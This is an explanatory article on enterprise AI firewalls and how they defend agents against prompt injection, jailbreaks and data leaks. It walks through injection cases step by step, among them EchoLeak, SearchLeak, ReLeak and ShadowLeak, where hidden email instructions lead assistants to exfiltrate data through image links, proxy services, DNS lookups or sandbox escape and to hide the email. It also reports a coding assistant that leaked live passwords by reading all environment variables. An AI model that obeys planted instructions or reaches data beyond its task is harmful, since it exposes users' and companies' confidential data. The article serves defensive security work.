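# How enterprise AI firewalls block prompt injection, jailbreaks and data exfiltration by AI agents

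## What an AI firewall is and what it is meant to stop

An AI firewall is software, separate from the language model, that inspects an AI system's traffic while the system runs. It checks the prompts people type, the documents and web pages the system retrieves, the answers the model writes and the requests the system sends to other programs. If something looks like an attack or a leak, the firewall can block it, edit it (by blanking out a card number, for example) or report it to a security team. Vendors also call this software "runtime guardrails" or an "AI protection system". Model developers train their models to refuse bad requests, but a company that gives a model access to its mail and customer records may want a check that does not depend on the model.

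### How an agent works, and why it confuses data with instructions

Much of the concern is about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (ordinary programs such as an email client or a database) and reading what they return. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes four parts of an agent: the model, a memory of earlier knowledge and actions, the tools, and the outside environment they reach. Some tools only fetch information, while others change something, for instance by sending an email or running a command.

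The developer of an agent writes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions, and the user types a request. Software joins the two into one text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with particular inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the context and passes the context to the model again. This repeats until the task is done. After a few rounds, the context may hold the developer's rules, a one-line request and several pages that strangers wrote.

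Developers do label these parts with special markers that show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which text is tool output. But the markers sit in the same stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process) as everything else. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues point out in *ASIDE* (2025) that a conventional model represents a given token by the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document, so the model has to infer which it is from the surrounding text. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which language models don't have.

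Models learn to recognize the developer's rules by their position, since those rules usually come first, but this habit is fragile. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to treat user text as material to work on and never as a command. In one test the trained model resisted every attack, but it resisted fewer than half after the researchers put some harmless general sentences ahead of the key instruction in the system prompt. The model had learned to favor whatever was closest to the start of the text.

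That model is old now, but newer ones have related trouble. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 1,080 small tasks in which different sources issued instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as five ways to capitalise a field name. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time. Across separate messages that advantage shrank, and often the later line won. A developer's policy placed first in the system message won only 6 to 17% of its conflicts with later lines in the Qwen 3 models, and 12 to 42% in Qwen 3.5. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models it won 63 and 76%. (All these percentages leave out replies that followed neither line.)

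OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users, so this kind of training probably helps, although the two model families also differ in other ways. But when a line in a tool output contradicted the user, the larger gpt-oss model still followed the line in about 31% of cases. These figures are not attack success rates, because the instructions were harmless one-liners and came from a tool that reads configuration settings, where instructions are not unusual. Commercial hosted models may also do better. By a keyword count, the models mentioned or hedged about the conflict in at most 3% of replies. This may be the greater security concern, because users would seldom learn that the agent had dropped an instruction.

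Researchers are trying to make the model itself separate data from instructions. Zverev and colleagues apply a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent data tokens, so the model represents data and instructions differently from its first layer. Averaged over several models, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. This is a real improvement, but a determined attacker could still succeed.

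### The attacks, and who is behind each

Suppose a wholesaler gives its accounts department an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up database records and sends replies. Its system prompt contains instructions to handle only invoices and to keep salaries and bank details private.

In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. For example, a clerk curious about a director's salary might type that the earlier rules no longer apply and ask for the figure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies an attack as direct when the attacker is the system's primary user.

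The same clerk asks the model for a convincing fake login page. The model refuses, so the clerk asks again with a story about a novelist doing research. This second request is a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. The user is again the attacker, but the attack targets the model's safety rules and doesn't have to expose any of the wholesaler's data.

Writers disagree about how "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" relate. Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* wrongly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under "direct prompting attacks", though it still describes an attacker "injecting" a jailbreak. The distinction matters in practice because a product that is good at detecting role-play jailbreaks in a chat window may be poor at detecting an inconspicuous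 instruction in an invoice. A single figure for "prompt attacks" can hide that difference.

The hidden request in the invoice is an indirect prompt injection. A fraudster emails the wholesaler a bill that includes a request to the agent for the list of suppliers, written in white text on a white background. When a clerk later asks the agent for a summary of the morning's post, the agent reads the hidden request too. The attacker is an outsider who wrote the content. The person using the agent has done nothing wrong but, NIST notes, is often the one harmed. Kim and colleagues regard the outsider as the most constrained attacker in their survey, but also a highly realistic one. The fraudster doesn't need a password, just a way to put text where the agent will read it.

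If the agent then mails out the supplier list, the result is data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation. Data can also leak without an attack. Another clerk might ask the agent to send a supplier its payment history, and the agent might attach the spreadsheet that covers every supplier. Or an employee might paste customer records into an outside chatbot to tidy the formatting. A filter that looks for the wording of an attack would miss both leaks, so the firewall has to examine what is leaving and where it is going.

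### How it differs from a web application firewall

The AI firewall takes its name from an older product, the web application firewall, which sits in front of a website and reads HTTP requests, the structured messages a browser sends to ask for a page or submit a form. Its core is a set of rules, such as one that rejects a form field containing a fragment of database code. The same rules always give the same request the same verdict, and an engineer can look up which rule was triggered. Some products also score requests statistically, but the rules still do much of the filtering.

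The textbook target of those rules is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for a surname or a postcode. The firewall is a second line of defence here, because developers can fix the flaw itself with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry to the database separately so that the entry can never run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no internal boundary between command and entry for a developer to enforce. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program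 that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

An AI firewall therefore has to judge language, and hand-written rules do this poorly. The same sentence, "Please forward the attached list to our auditors", can be routine in one email and an attempt at theft in another. Blocking known phrases does little because, as David C observes, an attacker has endless ways to reword them. AI firewalls therefore rely heavily on two kinds of model. A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. A judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text or an action is an attack. Either can be wrong about a particular text, and it is often hard to say why. NIST also warns that attackers can target these detection systems directly, and that the systems may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

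AI firewalls also contain fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, a list of permitted destinations or a ban on a particular tool. These rules work much like those of a web application firewall. David C wants designers to put more effort into such limits on what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model, and advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

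### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

Because detectors and judges make mistakes, a buyer needs to know how many and what kind. Each text a firewall examines is either an attack or harmless, and the firewall either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below describe a day on which an agent reads 10,000 texts, ten of them attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through |
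|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 (caught) | 1 (missed) |
| Harmless | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 (correctly passed) |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the firewall flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The security team would have to open 109 alerts to find nine attacks, and if the firewall blocks whatever it flags, it would interrupt legitimate work 100 times a day. False alarms outnumber detected attacks because attacks are rare in this example, as they probably are in most offices.

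A detector's threshold is the score above which it treats a text as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. A vendor can therefore reach almost any detection rate by setting the threshold low enough, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Two further measures describe the whole system. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, whether or not anything flagged them. It can be lower than the share of attacks that the firewall misses, because the model may ignore a planted instruction that reaches it. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence in place.

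### Who sells AI firewalls, and the ranking they cite

The large cloud providers offer AI firewalls alongside the models they host, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor. Network-security firms have added them to the services their customers already use. Palo Alto Networks sells Prisma AIRS, and Akamai sells Firewall for AI, which Meiri (2026) promotes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post on the company's blog. Start-ups developed much of the technology, and larger firms bought several of them in 2025: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought CalypsoAI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, CrowdStrike bought Pangea and Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Older test results may therefore name a company that another has since bought.

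Akamai's post is built around a ranking from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. In August, OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for applications built on large language models, with contributions from hundreds of specialists and data on thousands of incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third.

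Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP list rests on expert judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon. Some of the people doing the ranking also have a commercial interest. In the project's announcement, OWASP (2026) named the vendors F5 and WitnessAI as new sponsors, and Palo Alto Networks described itself there as a contributor to the list.

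The experts' ranking of sensitive information disclosure closely matches the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that such disclosure typically begins when users accidentally enter confidential data, as when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot.

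## How data leaves an organisation through an AI agent

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is open to data theft by prompt injection if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. For example, a fraudster who hides a request for the supplier list in an invoice succeeds only if the wholesaler's agent obeys the request, can open the list, and can send it somewhere the fraudster can collect it.

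### Why the theft needs all three conditions

Removing any one of the three conditions stops this kind of theft. If the wholesaler's agent cannot open the supplier list, it may obey the hidden request but has no list to send. If it reads only what the wholesaler's own staff write, the fraudster has no way to get the request to it. If it can only display text to the clerk, the list may wrongly appear in a summary, but it stays inside the company.

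An organisation can easily overlook a condition that is still present. For example, an internal database contains outside content if it stores what customers type into a web form. A tool that fetches web pages meets two conditions at once, because the page may contain an attacker's text and the request can carry data out. If an agent that already reads customer records is connected to that tool, it meets all three conditions, even though neither the tool nor the access to records looks dangerous alone.

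Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds to the problem because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A single tool can also be enough to leak data. The official MCP connector from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read bug reports that anyone could file, open private code and propose changes that outsiders could read.

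The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still obey a planted instruction to delete files or approve a false invoice.

A detector that screens incoming email lowers the chance that an attack gets through, but it doesn't remove any of the three conditions. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which counts as a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions at once. That advice is sound, but it rules out much of what companies want agents for. The wholesaler's agent, for example, needs all three to read suppliers' emails, look up records and reply. A company that wants such an agent has to limit each condition as far as the work allows.

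### The ways out, and who controls them

Many leaks use web addresses, which can contain extra text after the name of the site. When a program requests an address, the site's owner can read that text in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. If an agent writes a supplier's bank details into an address, the site's owner can read them as soon as any program requests that address.

| Channel | How data leaves | Who controls it |
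|---|---|---|
| Links and images in an answer | The address contains the data. Images often load automatically, while a link usually needs a click. | The maker of the program that displays the answer |
| Web requests | A tool opens an address that contains the data. | Whoever runs the agent: the company or its AI provider |
| Email and chat messages | The agent writes to an outside recipient. | The company, through its mail and chat settings |
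| Shared documents and code repositories | The agent writes the data where an outsider can read it. | The company's administrators, within the options of the hosting service |
| Code execution | A program that the agent writes and runs contacts an outside server. | Whoever runs the environment in which the code executes |
| Other agents | The agent passes the data to a second agent that has its own way out. | Whoever runs the second agent, which may be another company |

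Links were an early route for data leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, that a researcher reported in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters invisible to the user. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon solved a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying clickable links, which made the assistant less convenient to use.

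Web requests can be harder for a company to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web to compile reports. Researchers gave the agent access to a Gmail inbox containing an email with hidden instructions, and the agent visited a web address that contained sensitive data from the inbox. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, it might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and the case is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

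Blocking a connection may be too late to stop data from leaving. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. That name can contain data, and the lookup can carry it to an attacker's server before any connection begins. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in the agents that Salesforce sells for customer service and sales. Prompt injection combined with DNS lookups exposed customer records to attackers.

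A setting that restricts an agent's web search may still let data leave by another route. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's task tracker and internal wiki. Documents from both reached the attacker's logs despite the organisation's controls on web search. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI products, so it benefits from such findings, but an administrator could easily mistake a web-search setting for a ban on all outside traffic.

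### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the victim, and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) later reconstructed the attack from published material but did not repeat it.

Copilot met all three conditions. It could read the emails and files that its user could read, it drew on email from strangers, and its answers could contain links and images. Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for prompt injection. To limit what could leave, it used a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers and a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load material. Copilot could still combine a stranger's email with confidential files in a single context.

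The attack began with an email whose instructions were worded as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. The classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the planted instructions, picking out the most sensitive details and writing them into a web address in its answer. The instructions also included not mentioning the email, so the answer gave the employee no hint that an outsider had influenced it.

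The link filter should have removed the address, but it recognised only one way of writing a link in Markdown, the plain-text notation that Copilot uses for formatting, and the researchers used another. The theft still depended on the user clicking the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which the browser tries to load automatically. The content security policy blocked that request because the researchers' server was not on its list of allowed servers.

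But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the researchers routed the image through it. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the researchers' server with the confidential text in the address.

All three controls failed. The classifier and the link filter each missed a variation in how text was written, which is a common weakness of filters. The content security policy enforced its allowlist correctly, but the list included a service that would forward a request anywhere. The policy's failure is arguably more instructive because better detection of malicious wording would not have fixed it.

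Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, completed them on its own servers in May and published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the catalogue entry, tags the flaw as affecting a service that runs only on the vendor's side, so customers had nothing to install. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is one sentence on the flaw's effect, so customers also had little to check. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

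Reddy and Gujral write that, to fix the flaw, Microsoft now strips embedded images and the kind of link that evaded the filter from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot's answers in some settings. Stripping blocks particular techniques, while excluding outside communications removes one of the three conditions wherever a company uses it, though Copilot then ignores some relevant information.

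Reddy and Gujral also assessed, by reasoning rather than experiment, which of eight measures would have prevented the automatic leak. They expected four to work: human approval and three that restrict where data can go, namely limits on permitted addresses, a stricter content security policy, and a proxy that loads only approved images. They did not expect labelling outside text or scanning outgoing data to be enough. In their table, they also mark a default of using only internal sources as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The remark seems right to the extent that an email outside the context cannot influence the answer.

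### Demonstrations and thefts in 2026

In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another way to get data out of Copilot. The security firm Varonis devised the attack, which needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a search query, which Copilot's enterprise search treated as instructions. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only when the answer was complete, and the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list of permitted sites and fetched the attacker's address, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

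Microsoft fixed SearchLeak under CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical. The numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). This disagreement and the wider one over EchoLeak suggest that a severity score is a rough guide to how much such a flaw matters to a particular company.

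On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more attacks on Copilot, none of which needed a click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security and with it the team behind EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that each attack began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

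- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Bing fetched it (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file and sent the data out (CVE-2026-124132).
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions of its sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, and sent the data directly to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

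Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of the three routes. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September and the other two routes in mid-November, so the route through Bing stayed open for roughly three months after the report. Cato sells AI security, so it has a reason to publicise findings like these, but Microsoft's patches are strong evidence that the flaws were real.

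These fixes fit an older pattern. In June 2025, Willison listed 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft in AI products, and found that vendors had usually responded by blocking the route the data took out. This protects customers from that attack, but assistants keep gaining features, and in ReLeak, file creation and code execution each opened a new route.

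EchoLeak and ReLeak have no known victims, and SearchLeak was Varonis's own research. In September 2026, however, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a single operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. In the same month, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The card thefts differed from EchoLeak, ReLeak and SearchLeak in that the agents worked for the attacker, and the same appears to be true of the Spanish case. Such agents' traffic would not have passed through an AI firewall around a victim's own agents.

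No victims are known, and successful thefts by injection are probably still uncommon, but nobody is in a good position to count them. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have noticed at most a broken image, and a company may have no record of a request that leaves from its provider's servers. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents.

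### Leaks without an attacker

An accidental leak needs only two of the conditions, access to private data and a way out. When an employee pastes customer records into an outside chatbot, the harm depends on who can read the prompt. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes how Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, tested this between July and November 2026 by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web addresses and decoy login details, known as canaries, whose use would show that someone had obtained them. Third parties visited the addresses and used decoy logins for Amazon's cloud service.

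Dragos attributed this partly to break-ins at AI providers and partly to "inference marketplaces", companies that run models on behalf of other services, looking at customers' prompts without permission. The experiment shows that the risk from pasting extends beyond the provider whose name is on the chatbot. That risk may differ a good deal between a little-known marketplace and a provider with which a company has a contract. The two million is the number of prompts Dragos sent, not a measure of how often secrets leak, and the experiment did not measure how often employees paste confidential data.

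If an outside provider runs the model, whatever an agent reads goes to that provider as part of the context. This happens even when no employee pastes anything and the agent has no email tool or web access. An agent that reads more data than its task requires therefore also discloses more than necessary.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an example from a routine code review in November. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer (settings that programs share, often including passwords) and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files. TechRadar, which published the story, tagged it with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, so the account may come from a company that sells security products. The behaviour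 is still plausible, because reading everything nearby is a quick way for an agent to get past a missing file.

The wholesaler's agent makes a similar error when it emails one supplier a spreadsheet covering all of them. A list of approved recipients would not stop the email, because the recipient is a genuine supplier. The wholesaler could inspect the attachment before the email goes out. It could also give the agent a tool that returns only one supplier's records at a time, so the agent never has the full spreadsheet to send.

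## Where the firewall sits and what it can see

A firewall has to sit between the agent and the mail server to inspect an attachment before an email goes out. It can be placed at several points, each with access to a different part of the traffic, and even an excellent detector will miss an attack in text that never reaches it.

### One request, from the clerk to the tools and back

Suppose a clerk asks the wholesaler's agent to go through the morning's post and answer any supplier who is asking about a payment. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that apply while an agent runs, defines eight points at which software can check an agent. Two are the agent's start-up and shutdown. The other six lie along the path of the clerk's request:

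1. The clerk's message has arrived, but the model has not read it.
2. The agent's software has assembled the full context, including the system prompt, and is about to send it to the model.
3. The model has replied, perhaps with a tool call to read the inbox, but the software has not acted on the reply.
4. The software is about to run the tool with particular inputs.
5. The tool has returned the emails, but the software has not added them to the context.
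6. The model has written its final answer, but the clerk has not received it.

Points 2 to 5 repeat with every tool call. If one of the emails is an invoice with hidden instructions, point 5 is the earliest chance to catch them. If the model follows them and tries to email the supplier list to the fraudster, point 4 of that later round is the last chance to block that email. A check on the clerk's message would find nothing, because the clerk asked for something harmless.

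Software inside the agent can in principle check all six points. A firewall anywhere else can check only what passes through it.

| Placement | Can inspect | Misses | Who sets it up | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge (reverse proxy) | Users' messages and the application's answers | Tool calls, tool outputs and usually the system prompt | The network team | Traffic between the agent and its model or tools |
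| AI gateway | What applications send to models and what models return | Steps inside a provider's own service | Developers, who redirect their model requests | Applications that contact a provider directly |
| Application code | Whatever developers pass to it | Whatever they leave out | The developers of each application | Agents bought ready-made |
| Provider hooks | The parts of a conversation that the provider shares | Varies: final answers or tool outputs, for example | An administrator and whoever runs the checking service | Other providers, and products the hook doesn't cover |
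| Browser or endpoint software | What employees type, paste or upload | Agents that run on servers | IT staff, on each computer | Personal phones and computers |
| MCP gateway | Tool descriptions, inputs and outputs | Users' prompts and the model's answers | Whoever configures the agent's tools | Tools connected without it |

### At the network edge and at an AI gateway

A reverse proxy is a server that receives a website's traffic on the site's behalf and passes it on. Cloudflare sells a firewall of this kind and advertises that it works with any model and needs no integration work. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* says that an application on Akamai's own platform gets the firewall through a change of settings, while developers of an application hosted elsewhere have to write code that calls it. A reverse proxy can read encrypted traffic because the site's owner authorises it to decrypt that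 traffic. A network device without that authority can learn little more than which sites a computer is contacting.

A Cloudflare product manager told SC Media that the firewall could protect any model, wherever it was hosted, as long as the request and response passed through Cloudflare. That condition excludes much of what an agent does. A proxy in front of the clerks' chat page could catch a jailbreak that a clerk types, but it has no access to the emails and database records that the agent fetches behind that page.

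Text that reaches the edge may still lose its structure on the way to the detector. The security vendor NeuralTrust documents a setup that sends each whole request body as one block, so the detector cannot tell the system prompt from a retrieved document or the user's message. This matters because "Never reveal these rules" is normal in a system prompt but suspicious in an invoice. Developers can avoid the problem by separating the parts before sending them to the detector.

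An AI gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they use. Developers send their model requests to the gateway instead of the provider, which usually means changing an address and a key. The agent sends its whole context on every round, so the gateway can read the system prompt, the conversation history and the tool outputs. It can also read the tool calls in the model's replies, and can stop the agent from running a tool by withholding the reply that calls it. One gateway can therefore perform most of the six checks.

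A gateway that inspects the provider's responses can't block a tool call before it runs if the provider runs the tools itself. NeuralTrust's gateway for agents in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents, inspects the tool calls and outputs listed in Foundry's response, but Foundry has already run the tools by then. The gateway could withhold the answer, but it could not undo an action such as sending an email.

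A developer who has a provider's key can also skip the gateway. NeuralTrust's gateway reduces this risk by obtaining the provider's credentials itself, so applications hold only a key to the gateway.

### In the agent's own code

Developers can also call the firewall from any point they choose in the application's code. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* compares the placements of one product, and only application code and AI gateways let it monitor, block and redact both the model's inputs and its outputs.

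The disadvantage is that each team has to add the calls to its own agent, and a tool that someone forgets goes unchecked. Microsoft notes that the same rule often has to be rewritten for every framework (the ready-made software developers build agents on). Its specification is meant to fix this with a single rule file. In its example, a rule that forbids emails to outside recipients gives the same result in programs written in two programming languages.

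### Hooks offered by the model provider

A company that buys a finished agent can't add firewall calls to the agent's code, but the provider may offer a hook, a point where the provider's software pauses to get a verdict from an outside service.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, has a hook that lets an outside service check each tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the service receives the user's message, recent chat history, earlier tool outputs, and the proposed tool with its inputs. In the documentation's example, the service blocks an agent from emailing a customer with a stranger's address in the blind-copy field. The hook covers only agents that choose their own tools, not "classic" agents, which follow fixed steps.

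A product may ignore much of what a hook provides. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. It could catch a forbidden address, but it couldn't compare the email with what the user had asked for. Microsoft (2026) says its Defender, which uses the same hook, evaluates the intent and destination of each action in context. A buyer should therefore ask what a product analyses as well as what it receives. Neither product can use this hook to stop a malicious email from reaching the model, because the hook doesn't run when a tool returns its output.

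Anthropic launched a broader hook for Claude Enterprise, its service for large organisations, in beta on 5 August 2026. The announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), presents it as data loss prevention, meaning the inspection of outgoing content for sensitive data. A server run by the customer or a security vendor returns the verdict. Vendors can also use the hook to look for attacks, as Check Point's *Claude Inference Hooks Integration* does. One configuration covers Claude's chat, coding and office products, with nothing to install on employees' computers.

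According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation, each time the model is about to run, Anthropic sends the server the conversation so far, including any new tool output, and waits for a response. The server can therefore catch the hidden request in an invoice before Claude reads it, which the Copilot Studio hook can't do. An optional setting, on by default in new configurations, adds a check before tools run.

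The hook has gaps of its own:

- The server does not check the final answer before the user receives it.
- It receives text extracted from files but no images, so a screenshot of a salary list goes uninspected.
- It never receives system prompts or tool definitions, and Anthropic may leave out calls to some built-in tools, such as those that read the user's past chats.
- The hook does not cover companies that reach Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

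Leaving the answer unchecked is probably the most serious gap for data theft. If an attacker tried EchoLeak's image trick on a product with this hook, the server would have to catch the planted email on its way in, because the answer would not appear in the transcript until the user sent another message. By then, the image might have loaded.

Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* describes three limits on what the server can see and block. The check before a tool call contains only Claude's latest message, so the server has to keep the earlier transcript if it is to compare the call with the user's request. One verdict covers all the tool calls in a reply, so the server can't allow some and refuse others. And when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a tool on the programmer's computer, the server can block the call before it runs but can see the result only when Claude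 Code sends it back.

Some providers also run the detector themselves. Microsoft offers guardrails in Foundry at four points: user input, tool call, tool output and final answer. They apply only to agents built in Foundry's agent service. If an agent is given its own guardrail, it replaces the one attached to the agent's model, so any check the administrator doesn't copy across stops running.

### On employees' computers and in front of the tools

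A provider's hook runs after the text has left the company, so stopping an employee from sending customer records to a chatbot requires a check on the employee's computer. CrowdStrike's browser extension can block or redact what someone submits, but it only reports on the chatbot's answers. For desktop programs, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Endpoint Collector* offers network inspection on Windows, which reports inputs without blocking them and doesn't capture outputs.

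CrowdStrike notes that the extension requires a company-managed computer, so an employee using a personal phone bypasses it, as does any agent that runs on a server. ShadowLeak's requests, for example, came from OpenAI's servers, where customers cannot install anything.

An MCP gateway sits between an agent and its tool servers. CrowdStrike's version can block or redact tool inputs and outputs. It can also block tool descriptions, which the model reads when choosing a tool and where an attacker could plant instructions. CrowdStrike recommends it for desktop programs whose code a company can't change. But it doesn't read prompts or answers, so it has no record of whether the clerk asked for an email. It also covers only the tools connected through it, so it misses calls to an unregistered MCP server that an employee has added or to a tool that doesn't use MCP.

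If the wholesaler built its own agent, an AI gateway would be a sensible start because it can read both the invoice and the outgoing email. It would not catch pasted customer records, because detecting those requires software in the browser.

### Blocking, redacting, asking or logging

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three responses. The guardrail can block the content, mask it with a label such as "{EMAIL}", or only record what it found. Masking works only for sensitive information, since there is no obvious way to mask a malicious instruction and keep the rest of the request intact. Microsoft's specification also allows a warning or a referral to a person, which suits rare and serious actions better than routine ones.

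Where the firewall sits limits these choices. Anthropic's and Copilot Studio's hooks can only allow or deny. If an administrator sets a CrowdStrike rule to redact card numbers in Copilot Studio, the product logs the finding but lets the whole request through unredacted.

Blocking a message can also disrupt a long conversation. Claude's products send the whole transcript each time, so the user's next request includes the denied message, and the server may well deny that request too. The user has to edit the offending message or start a new conversation.

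Logging without blocking is a good way to begin. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes a "shadow mode" in which the server returns verdicts on real traffic but nothing is blocked, so before turning on blocking, a security team can count the requests it would interrupt. Administrators can also exempt certain roles or inspect only a percentage of requests. They need to change these settings later, because requests outside the sample go through uninspected even if the organisation has chosen to block whenever the server fails.

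### Waiting for the verdict and holding back text

LiteLLM's AI gateway can run a check before, during or after the model call, according to its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation. Running the check during the call saves time, and the gateway can still stop a bad answer because it holds the response until the check finishes. But the provider has already received the prompt by then, so the check can't keep customer records from reaching it. Checks on tool calls with lasting effects have to finish before the calls run.

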